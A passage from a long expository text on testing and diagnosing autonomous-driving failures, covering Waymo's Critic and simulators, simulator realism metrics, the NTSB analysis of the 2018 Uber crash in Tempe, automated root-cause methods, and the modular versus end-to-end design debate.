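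It is hard to say how often this would happen on a road. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical perception errors produced no collision in any situation. By the 3/m rule, 100 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 3%, so the collisions found later don't contradict that result. The errors also seem to be isolated, since small random changes to them usually made the collision disappear while the score stayed high. But under a statistical model of the detector's mistakes, the individual errors were fairly likely, and nobody can add up the probability of all errors of this kind.

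The program also wrote the errors directly into the planner's input, and nobody showed that a camera image or lidar scan would produce them. The results are therefore better evidence about the planner and the software that feeds it than about the detector. In some runs, the errors gradually moved a vehicle's tracked position away from its true position, which is a specific weakness that engineers can work on.

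### What practitioners do

Good methods don't help much if engineers don't use them. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 machine-learning practitioners from fields such as medical imaging, airport luggage screening and banking. Each had to decide whether an imaginary model, designed to identify rooms for blind people, was ready for release. The model was trained on photographs from the web, which tend to be bright and professional, but its users would be taking their own pictures at home. The researchers had also planted misleading patterns, such as a television in every living room.

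Most participants started with the kinds of room with the most errors. Only six worried about mistakes the model would make with high confidence, and only two raised changes such as poorer lighting. Three quarters of those with moderate or long experience of computer vision discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them. Most did not know the research literature on debugging these models. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore", referring to heatmaps of the input image. Two experienced participants instead began with the rarest errors, because they expected to learn the most from them.

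The study is small and didn't focus on self-driving companies, which probably search more systematically. But developers who work down from the largest error count, as the study describes, would overlook the 60 pedestrians at dusk.

### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo's fleet covers too many miles for people to watch all of its driving. It drives nearly 4 million miles a week. At a guessed average of 15 mph, that is about 270,000 hours, which would take more than 6,000 people working full time to watch. Waymo therefore uses its automated Critic to review these miles, along with tens of billions of simulated ones. The Critic checks for traffic violations and unsafe driving, as well as clumsy turns and uncomfortable braking. Engineers concentrate on the most complicated cases.

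Waymo builds its driving software, called the Driver, and its Simulator and Critic from one large foundation model. It first adapts that model into a large "teacher" for each job. The teachers are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do.

The Driver practises in simulation, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions, so developers can find a failure before it happens on the road. The Critic reviews miles driven on the road and can catch other failures before they hurt anyone.

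Waymo writes that a Driver without a good Critic risks "grading its own homework". A Critic that shares blind spots with the Driver could also miss far more mistakes than its usual error rate suggests. Suppose the Critic misses 5% of the Driver's mistakes when the two err independently. If half of the Driver's mistakes instead come from a shared blind spot, and the Critic misses all of those and 5% of the rest, it misses 52.5% overall.

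A shared blind spot matters more for some mistakes than for others. The Critic reviews a log after the event, so it can presumably use what happened next. If the Driver fails to anticipate a pedestrian who then walks out, the log shows her walking out. Hindsight helps less if both models misinterpret a sign, because the rest of the log may not reveal the error. In Austin, the school district documented Waymo's illegal passes of school buses using evidence that did not depend on Waymo's models. It is unclear whether the Critic had also flagged them.

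Developers can measure how often a Critic misses mistakes by planting known mistakes in the logs, or by having people review a random sample of the drives it approved. The sample has to be large, because even if reviewers found nothing wrong in 3,000 approved drives, up to one in every 1,000 could still be bad under the 3/m rule. Waymo's public descriptions of the Critic don't include a miss rate.

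### Why replay misses failures

Log replay takes few resources and uses real sensor data, but it cannot reveal failures that build up through the car's own actions. For example, a driving network might steer slightly too far left, so that the car drifts 10 centimetres every second. In a replay, each new frame comes from where the original car was, so the test shows the same harmless 10-centimetre error again and again. In a closed-loop test, each new frame comes from where the network has steered the car. After ten seconds the car is a metre off course, in a position that the network's training data may barely cover, and the steering may get worse.

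Replay also leaves out how other people would react to the car's new behavior. Suppose a driver in the recording slowed down to let a Waymo car merge. If a new version of the software hesitates, the recorded driver slows down anyway, and the test shows no problem. A real driver might have given up waiting and closed the gap just as the car began to move, causing a collision. A closed-loop test can reveal that collision, but not if the simulated drivers always give way.

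In closed-loop testing, the car can leave the recorded route, and no sensor data exists for what it would see there. Some simulators rebuild the scene in three dimensions from the recording, but according to Waymo the images break down when the new route is too different. Waymo's World Model, which adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates the missing camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it by changing the car's actions, rearranging the road and its traffic, or describing a scene in words. They can replay a drive in which the car gave way and see what would have happened if it had gone ahead. They can also turn dashcam footage into a test, or request something the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant.

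If the car takes a new route past a parked van, the model generating the test data has to make up whatever the cameras never saw behind the van. The test then shows how the car would behave in a plausible version of that street, which is useful for finding failures, but it can't establish what would have happened on the original drive.

### Measuring a simulator's realism

Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Waymo has since told Axios that internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*).

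Raquel Urtasun, founder of the Canadian self-driving truck company Waabi, reports a score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World, in *Simulator realism* (2025). She argues that a simulator should be judged by how the truck drives in it, not by how convincing its pictures look. She also rejects comparing overall statistics, because a truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and in reality, but for imaginary pedestrians in one and scraps of tyre in the other.

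Waabi instead recreates a real drive in the simulator, runs the same software there and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

In *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun told TTNews that when a truck travels 30 metres in one second, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Simulations drift from reality over time, so Waabi compares the two in many thousands of snippets of about 20 seconds each.

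Comparing the same event in simulation and in reality is a much better test than looking at the pictures, but an average can hide the failures that matter, as it did for the pedestrian detector. Suppose 99 snippets out of 100 score 99.9%, and the last scores only 80% because the real truck braked hard for a false alarm that the simulator didn't reproduce. The average would still be 99.7%. Urtasun gives a missing false alarm as an example of what makes the two paths diverge. The lowest scores, and the events behind them, would be more informative than the average. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company Wayve, told TTNews that 99.7% was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details.

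A paired test also needs a real event to compare with the simulation. The five examples Waabi published with the score are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit. Good agreement on these gives some reason to trust the simulator in similar traffic, but much less reason to trust it with the rare dangers that are the main reason for using one, such as a mattress flying off a lorry.

### Scenes nobody thought to generate

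Each of these methods searches within limits that people have set. Error clustering can find only mistakes that are already in the test set. 3DB varies the factors its user has chosen, and the lidar study could find only failures caused by rain. A generated world removes some of these limits, since engineers can describe almost any scene in words, but a person or program still has to request the scene.

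Koopman told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. He also worries that there is no outside reference when one AI system tests another: "You have AI talking to AI." Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, says that using simulated data both to build and to validate these models will lead to deaths. Her objection is strongest when developers use no real measurements. Waabi's paired runs and Waymo's road logs provide real measurements, but only for situations that have already occurred.

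Testing can miss familiar hazards as well as rare ones. Waymo can simulate a flooded street with furniture floating in it, yet it recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026). Such hazards can also combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that no test included. Waymo says that driving without a human reveals situations that simulation and supervised driving can hide, so some failures will still appear first on public roads.

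## How is a failure traced to the part that caused it?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The system was modular and kept detailed logs, so the NTSB could trace the failure from one part to the next in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

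### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, at a spot with no crosswalk. The table shows how the system labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
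| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the places where the system had already seen it) and from a goal that depended on its label. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, explains that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history and so usually treated the object as stationary. If the label then stayed the same, the software gave a vehicle or bicycle its usual goal of following its lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal.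 This is why the system repeatedly located Herzberg for about four seconds as she walked towards the car's lane without ever predicting that she would enter it.

The planner produced a path around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds that path no longer worked, and the system recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to give itself time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. No alert sounded when the delay began.

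When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent the crash. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The car had already slowed slightly, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

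### How investigators knew

Uber's system had logged its labels, predicted paths and planned actions, and the company gave investigators a playback of the sensor data. The Volvo's own control modules had recorded the car's motion separately, and the two sets of measurements agreed. Without the logged labels and paths, investigators would have known that the car failed to brake, but not that it had been detecting Herzberg for more than five seconds. (How far outsiders can get without a company's cooperation is a separate problem.)

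Investigators checked the operator's statement against other records. She told them that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her report unusual events, but its log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. A streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. A camera facing her showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down to where she had put her phone.

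The video from the car's forward camera was misleading by itself. Investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found it much brighter than in the video, where Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The video suggests that even a careful driver would have seen her too late, but a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

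Engineers would have to look inside the classifier to find out why the perception system mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, because the reason isn't in any of these records.

### Separating the faults

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but a person pushing a bicycle at night is hard to classify, and any perception system will sometimes get a label wrong. The prediction fault seems worse, because the system was designed to ignore an object's earlier positions when predicting its path if the object's label had changed. The software also couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

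Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed very little, although the braking fault is often described as that delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking could no longer have prevented the crash, so without the delay the software would only have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second earlier. For the car to brake hard, Uber would also have had to allow hard braking when it could reduce the impact but not prevent it.

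Even if the car had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, the limit on how fast braking could build up would have greatly affected the impact speed. By a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg at that point and would still have hit her at about 35 mph with its deceleration increasing at the limit of 5 m/s³. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

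The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have provided a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

The remaining faults concern people. The operator was not watching the road, and Uber had made her job harder by going from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. Uber also rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing its operators, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

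The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

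The statement of probable cause does not mention any specific software fault, although the report criticises the prediction and braking design elsewhere. This omission makes sense for a test car whose safety depended on a human operator. But an engineer who wanted the car to drive without an operator could not use the statement to decide what to fix, because every software fault would have remained even if the operator had been perfectly attentive.

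### Replaying the crash and replacing a part

To find out which software fault caused a failure, engineers can start with log replay, which means running the original software again on the recorded data. If the failure doesn't recur, something outside the recording may have contributed, such as the timing of messages between computers. If it does recur, they can change the software and rerun it on the same data.

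Uber ran the sensor data from the Tempe crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber had changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. The new version contained these and other changes, so the result is evidence that the combination worked, but not that any one change was necessary.

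Engineers can test one part at a time by substitution. They replace its output with the correct output, leave everything else alone and see whether the failure disappears. In Tempe, they could have replaced the changing labels with a constant "pedestrian". That might have prevented the failure, because the old software could sometimes use a person's measured velocity to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. They could also have left the wrong labels in place and restored the tracking history. That might have worked too, because the history would have contained several seconds of movement across the road.

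In counterfactual simulation, engineers model a crash, including the car and the people around it, then change one condition and calculate what would have happened. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking in the Herzberg crash, with 20 variations in her walking speed and angle. The simulated system started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

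This doesn't mean that Volvo's system had an 85% chance of saving her, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possible movements, not in proportion to how likely they were. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors. When braking would have started, the real car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians.

### Automating the substitution

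Testing parts by hand is slow when a perception system has ten modules and several may be wrong at once. In a 2025 conference paper, *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues automated this testing for systems that combine lidar and camera detections.

Their program represents perception as a graph, with an arrow from each module to the modules that use its output. It checks each output for missing objects, objects that don't exist, wrong classes, and errors in measurements such as position. In a simulated scene the correct objects are known, so the program can overwrite any module's output with the right answer. It then searches for the cause as follows:

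1. Where two branches of the graph meet, it corrects the output of the shorter branch and reruns the scene. If the combined result becomes correct, it keeps that branch and sets the other aside. If not, it investigates the other branch and the module that combines them.
2. In the remaining chain of modules, it corrects the whole first half. If the failure persists, the second half contains a faulty module.
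3. It tests the first half separately, by looking at the output halfway along the chain. Otherwise a fault later in the chain could hide one earlier on.
4. It keeps halving until it has either cleared or blamed every module.

The researchers tried this on Autoware in a driving simulator. They used seven groups of real faults that developers had reported and inserted another 12 groups themselves. They scored each method with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of blamed modules that were really at fault) and R is recall (the share of faulty modules that the method found). A method needs both to be high to score well.

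| Method | Real faults | One inserted fault | Two inserted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95.4% | 96.7% | 88.6% |
| Adaptive interventional debugging | 75.0% | 94.2% | 63.6% |
| Driving violation cause analysis | 67.2% | 91.2% | 57.3% |

The two older methods do well when there is one fault, but they find fewer than half of the faulty modules when there are two. One stops searching once it finds a faulty module, and the other assumes there is only one. The new method needed about three substitutions and less than five minutes to trace a typical real fault.

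Wang and colleagues also drove a test car around a small community until its perception failed. In one case it missed a pedestrian standing very close to a parked car 13 metres ahead. The program traced the error to the module that groups neighbouring lidar points into objects, and when the researchers corrected that module's output, the system detected the pedestrian. In a similar simulated case, the module had grouped a cyclist and the vehicle beside them as one object.

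Substitution can also rule out a component. In simulation, Autoware stopped in front of a ramp, and the program found no cause in object recognition. The researchers then found that the planner was receiving unfiltered lidar points as well as the finished list of objects, and was treating the points on the ramp as an obstacle. Testing the detector would not have revealed this fault, because it was in how the planner was connected. Autoware's developers confirmed the problem.

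One weakness of substitution is that its corrections are perfect. Even if a flawless lidar detector would have prevented a failure, engineers may not be able to build one, and the detector may not be the best part to repair. The next module may be too sensitive to ordinary errors, as Uber's path prediction was to changes in an object's label.

### Cross-checking when nobody knows the right answer

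A car on the road has no simulator to supply correct answers, but it can compare its sensors with one another. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) presents a method that uses such comparisons to identify faults while the car is driving. The method, called a diagnostic graph, links each possible fault to the tests that might reveal it.

They applied it to Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, which detects obstacles separately by lidar, camera and radar and then fuses the results. The three separate outputs and the fused one form six pairs, and each pair has three tests, making 18 in total. One test fails if the number of obstacles differs within the area both outputs cover, another if the positions of a matched obstacle differ by more than 2.5 metres, and the third if its classes differ.

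A single failed test can't identify the culprit. If the camera reports two obstacles and the lidar reports three, either could be wrong. But if the camera also disagrees with the radar and the fused result, while those agree with the lidar, the camera is the likely source. Tests make mistakes too, so the researchers use probabilities. In one of their models, the chance that a test passes is

P(pass) = ∏ᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)^(1−fᵢ)

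Here fᵢ is 1 if fault i is present and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is the chance that the fault makes the test fail, and aᵢ is the chance of a false alarm about it. Suppose d is 0.9 and a is 0.05 for both the camera and the lidar. If only the camera has missed an obstacle, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. A program then looks for the combination of faults that best explains all 18 results.

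If both sensors have missed an obstacle, the formula gives a 1% chance that the test will pass. But if they missed the same obstacle, their counts agree and the test will pass. The formula treats the two faults as independent chances to fail the test, so it gives the highest chance of detection to a case the comparison may be unable to detect.

In one simulated drive, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. When the deer moved out of the radar's view, the camera and lidar both missed it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

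Across ten other kinds of scene, the method was 96.7% accurate in identifying faulty outputs and 83.0% accurate in identifying which module had failed. These figures include correct reports that nothing was wrong. Its usefulness is better measured by the share of reported faults that were real, about 85%, and the share of actual faults it found, about 67%. A crude rule that always blamed the less trusted sensor identified faulty modules slightly more accurately, at 85.6%. The researchers split their data at random, so some test samples came from 0.3 seconds before or after a training sample. This probably made the scores higher than they would be on new roads.

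Antonante and colleagues also calculate how many simultaneous faults their 18 tests are guaranteed to identify, which depends on how reliable the tests are. The number is five if every test fails whenever one of the faults it covers is present. It drops to three if a test may pass when all the faults it covers are present at once, and to zero if a test may pass whenever any fault is present.

Similar checks might have helped in Tempe. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip because it did not treat a changing label as a failure. Antonante and colleagues also tried a version that compares a sensor's output with its own output a moment earlier, which could have flagged the alternating labels several seconds before impact. Uber would still have had to decide how the car should respond to the warning, and frequent label changes would cause many false alarms.

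### When several changes would each have worked

A fused perception system often has more than one route to the right answer, so it fails only when every route fails, and engineers can repair the failure by correcting any one of them. Wang and colleagues scored their program against whichever route best matched its answer, and it scored 97.5% on real faults in the full camera and lidar system. The score fell to 78.3% when they counted the faulty modules on all the routes, so the program is considerably better at finding one sufficient repair than at finding everything that was broken.

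Some faults also have to be repaired together. In one test on Apollo, the system missed two pedestrians. Correcting the camera detector alone did not help because the fusion module discarded the correct detection, so both modules needed correcting. The method can handle this case because each fault was enough to cause the failure by itself, but it does not handle faults that cause a failure only in combination. Wang and colleagues found no such cases among Autoware's reported faults and left the problem unsolved.

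The Tempe crash as a whole was such a combination. Either an attentive operator or better path prediction would probably have prevented it, even without the other. An investigation that stopped at the first change that prevented the crash could therefore name either the operator's inattention or the poor path prediction as the cause, and have a convincing experiment to support it.

Some repairs would prevent a wider range of failures than others. Keeping the tracking history would help with any moving object whose label is uncertain. Making the system expect pedestrians to cross anywhere helps only when it recognises a pedestrian, so that change alone might not have helped Herzberg. Engineers can compare repairs by testing each one separately on variations of the scene, such as a person pushing a pram or walking faster. A repair that works only on the original recording has probably fixed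 a detail of that night rather than the failure mode.

### When the car no longer follows the recording

A recording doesn't change when the car drives differently, so Uber's rerun is most trustworthy up to the moment when the new software would have braked, more than four seconds before impact. If the car had then braked at 3 m/s², it would have been 6 metres behind its recorded position after two seconds and 24 metres behind after four, so the recorded lidar data would no longer have matched what its sensors would have detected.

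The replay is therefore good evidence that the new software would have recognised her, but the claim that it would have prevented the crash depends on a calculation of what would have happened next. That calculation has a wide safety margin. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away and could have stopped with steady braking of about 2.6 m/s², well under half of what Uber's software allowed. It could have stopped before reaching her whether she walked on, hesitated or turned back.

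Volvo's simulation has much less room for error, because the simulated car began braking only 1.4 seconds before impact. In the 17 variations without a collision, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear. The simulation assumed that she kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed, but the video shows her looking over her shoulder towards the car about a second before it hit her. If she had stopped when she saw it braking hard, it might still have struck her.

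Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. With its factory braking switched on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The test did not have to assume ideal sensors, but the dummy did not react to the approaching car as Herzberg might have.

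## Should a driving system be built in parts that can be checked?

Investigators could trace the Tempe failure from one part of Uber's system to the next, which may not be possible in a system built as a single network. Many developers have moved towards single networks anyway, and in 2026 companies with a product to sell are the most vocal about whether developers should do so.

Hardly anyone still defends the oldest modular designs, which use a separate model for each small task and connect the models with hand-written rules. Even Waymo calls this "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes unmaintainable at scale. People now mostly disagree about how much readable structure to keep in a system whose parts train together, and what checks to put around it.

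### The case for training everything together

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, defended end-to-end learning at a research workshop in June 2026 in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. He concedes that a modular system is easier to debug, but thinks its performance has a low ceiling.

Elluswamy's argument is partly that information gets lost between perception and the planner. Suppose a detector gives an object a 60% chance of being a plastic bag and a 40% chance of being a small dog. If it sends the planner only the likelier label, the car will drive straight on. It could send both probabilities, but Elluswamy doubts that this works well in practice, because errors in one part affect all the others. Training the whole network together lets the early layers learn to keep the information needed for the final decision.

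He also argues that some judgments are too hard to write as rules. One of his videos shows a car moving into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A programmer would have to specify how bad it is to drive through water compared with crossing the centre line, and the right balance depends on how far ahead the car can see. In another video, a car waits for the last of several chickens to cross, and in a third, a car reverses and goes around some geese that are staying put. Tesla's network learned to do this from examples of driving, without anyone defining what a bird intends. However, Tesla chose these clips, so they don't show how often its cars misjudge such situations.

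The last part is scale. Tesla's software runs in 1.3 million vehicles, which can supply examples of rare events, and a single network can train on all of those examples. Elluswamy says the first version released in China drove there without any Chinese training data. That is decent evidence that the network learned something general about driving, although a modular system might have been able to do the same.

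Research on the lost-information argument is mixed. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the scene representation before it reached the planner made closed-loop driving substantially more robust, although many designers had expected finer detail to help. Compression may help because a planner that receives less detail has fewer accidental patterns to pick up. Elluswamy himself describes this difficulty. Tesla's network has to reduce about two billion small pieces of input to two numbers, the next steering and acceleration, and it could wrongly learn to brake because tree branches are moving. But the compressed representation was still learned, so the result doesn't support using a hand-written list of objects.

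### What becomes harder to test

Engineers working on a modular car can trace a failure from part to part, test the detector alone on thousands of labelled images, and replace it with a better one that produces the same kind of object list. In a jointly trained network, the numbers passed between layers have no fixed meaning. Retraining can change what they represent, so an earlier test of the network's first half may not apply afterwards.

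Mobileye, which sells driving chips and software to carmakers, argues for separate parts in *Compound AI* (2025). Its system uses different models for sensing, planning and acting. It also has written safety rules that no network has to learn, and several sensing paths that are meant to be independent. Mobileye measures perception failures separately from failures of driving policy.

Rare failures could be much easier to test for if a driving system has parts that fail independently. Suppose a camera system misses a dangerous object in one encounter out of 10,000, and so does a separate system using lidar and radar. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same object in one encounter out of 100 million. By the 3/m rule, about 30,000 encounters without a miss would support the one-in-10,000 rate for each system, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

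This estimate assumes that the two systems fail independently. If 1% of each system's misses have a cause that also defeats the other, such as heavy spray, the pair will fail about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. The 30,000 encounters can't rule this out, because engineers would almost certainly see no joint failure in either case. They would need far more testing or a good understanding of why each system fails.

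Mobileye once made a stronger claim in *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving?*, which allowed that an end-to-end system might go a few hours between failures, far too short for a driverless car. By June 2026 Tesla was running cars with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas, so that estimate now looks much too pessimistic.

### Waymo's objection, and what each company has to gain

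Waymo criticized pure end-to-end systems in an August 2026 blog post, warning that "You can't build trust with a black box." Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, went further in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, where he said such systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation. Neither the post nor the interview gives the test results behind that judgment.

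Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Tesla has an equally clear interest, because it has already sold a great many cars without lidar, and these are worth more if cameras and a single network are enough for self-driving. Elluswamy also told his audience that anyone without a Tesla should buy one. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, had raised $2.8 billion by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

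The companies may also be exaggerating their differences. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who notes that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, which may still have separate parts. Waymo's network has three large parts, and corrections pass backwards through all of them during training. Wayve's own diagram includes a separate "safety expert" subsystem. The article suggests that Tesla and Wayve play down such parts because investors like the idea of a radical break.

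### Readable outputs from a jointly trained network

According to Elluswamy, Tesla's developers can inspect more than the steering its network produces. They can also have the network predict vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, build a three-dimensional model of its surroundings, and answer questions in plain language. If a car parks too close to a white car, they can check whether the three-dimensional model put the white car in the wrong place. If it drives towards a row of cones, they can check whether the network had detected that the road was closed.

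In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said that the control actions are the only output that matters in the car, and that everything else is auxiliary. In a strictly modular system, the planner gets its information about the white car only from the object list, so a correct list means that the planner had the right information. In Tesla's network, the three-dimensional model could be correct while the steering depended on something else. A correct extra output therefore doesn't rule out a perception fault, although a wrong one is a useful clue. To find out what the steering did depend on, engineers need tools for examining the network's internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite that activity as a few features that people can sometimes name.

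Waymo gives its readable outputs a larger role. One part of its network quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. A second, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, where the lane may be clear but the car should still turn around. A third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The first part sends the third a list of objects and embeddings, which are learned strings of numbers that can carry details nobody thought to list. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check the object list separately.

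General Motors describes a similar design in *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), a name Mobileye also uses. Agarwal says that readable tracks and maps make it clearer which component was at fault. GM wants to sell everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars on this one system, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the design as combining the strengths of both approaches.

These designs are easier to diagnose than a single opaque network. But the embeddings, which carry information an object list would lose, make the substitution tests that worked well on Autoware less conclusive. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian. Engineers can add her to the object list and run the scene again, but the embeddings still come from the part that missed her. If the car still doesn't brake, the planner may be faulty, or it may have relied on the embeddings. Engineers can't find out which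 by substituting a correct embedding, because nobody can write one by hand.

A driving system may not need readable outputs to score well. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) suggests that a planner can do about as well without extra training in perception, provided its internal representations are aligned with those of a suitable general-purpose vision model. The case for readable outputs therefore rests largely on their use in debugging and on the fact that any safety check needs a description of the scene to check against.

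### A second check on every path

Waymo's validation layer checks each path the driving network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Suppose a car is about to turn left and needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane. An oncoming vehicle is 45 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in three seconds. The layer should reject the turn, regardless of how the network produced it.

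Such a layer is attractive partly because rejecting a bad path is usually easier than finding a good one. It can catch a path that runs through a detected object, a bend too tight for the car's speed, or a sudden nonsensical output.

The layer can't catch an error in a scene description that it shares with the planner. It approves a path that is safe in the described scene, but the people on the road need the path to be safe in the real one. If the description wrongly places the oncoming vehicle 75 metres away, the vehicle appears to be five seconds from the car, and the layer will approve the turn. If the description omits the vehicle, the turn looks safer still. In both cases, the car will turn into the vehicle's path even if the planner and the layer work perfectly. Stricter rules about gaps would help with small errors in distance, but no such rule helps with a missing vehicle.

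Waymo's layer, which the company calls independent, may be more independent in its judgment than in its perception. In December 2025 Waymo wrote that the part of the network that generates paths also generates signals for validating them, and that the readable objects support safety checks in the car. Waymo doesn't explain in that post or the August one how much sensor processing the layer does for itself. Agarwal says more explicitly that in GM's design the path generator and the guardrails can use the same perception outputs.

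The obvious remedy is a check that doesn't depend on the main detector. A simple program that searched the raw lidar data for any solid object could stop the car for a pedestrian the detector had missed. The Volvo's factory braking, which Uber switched off in Tempe, was separate in this way. The drawback is false alarms. Autoware, for example, stopped in front of a ramp when raw lidar points reached its planner.

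Nvidia, which sells the computers that run many of these systems, instead pairs a conventional driving system with a newer reasoning model. Each proposes a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). A disagreement between the two could expose an error that a single system would miss, at least if each interprets the sensor data separately. But the arbitration layer still needs some description of the scene to decide which path is better.

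A check also brings back the problem of judgments that are hard to write down. A firm rule against entering the oncoming lane would have blocked Tesla's detour around the puddle. If the check allows exceptions, developers have to write or train the same trade-off that Elluswamy says programmers can't write. Waymo's layer uses learned models, which may handle exceptions better than fixed rules, but developers have another network to verify. Limits such as tyre grip are much easier to enforce.

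### Has anyone measured the difference?

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, an October 2026 review, finds a lack of comprehensive studies comparing the two approaches and no standard benchmark for comparing them. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a pair of simulator studies of eight openly available driving programs, reported by Li, Sifakis and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

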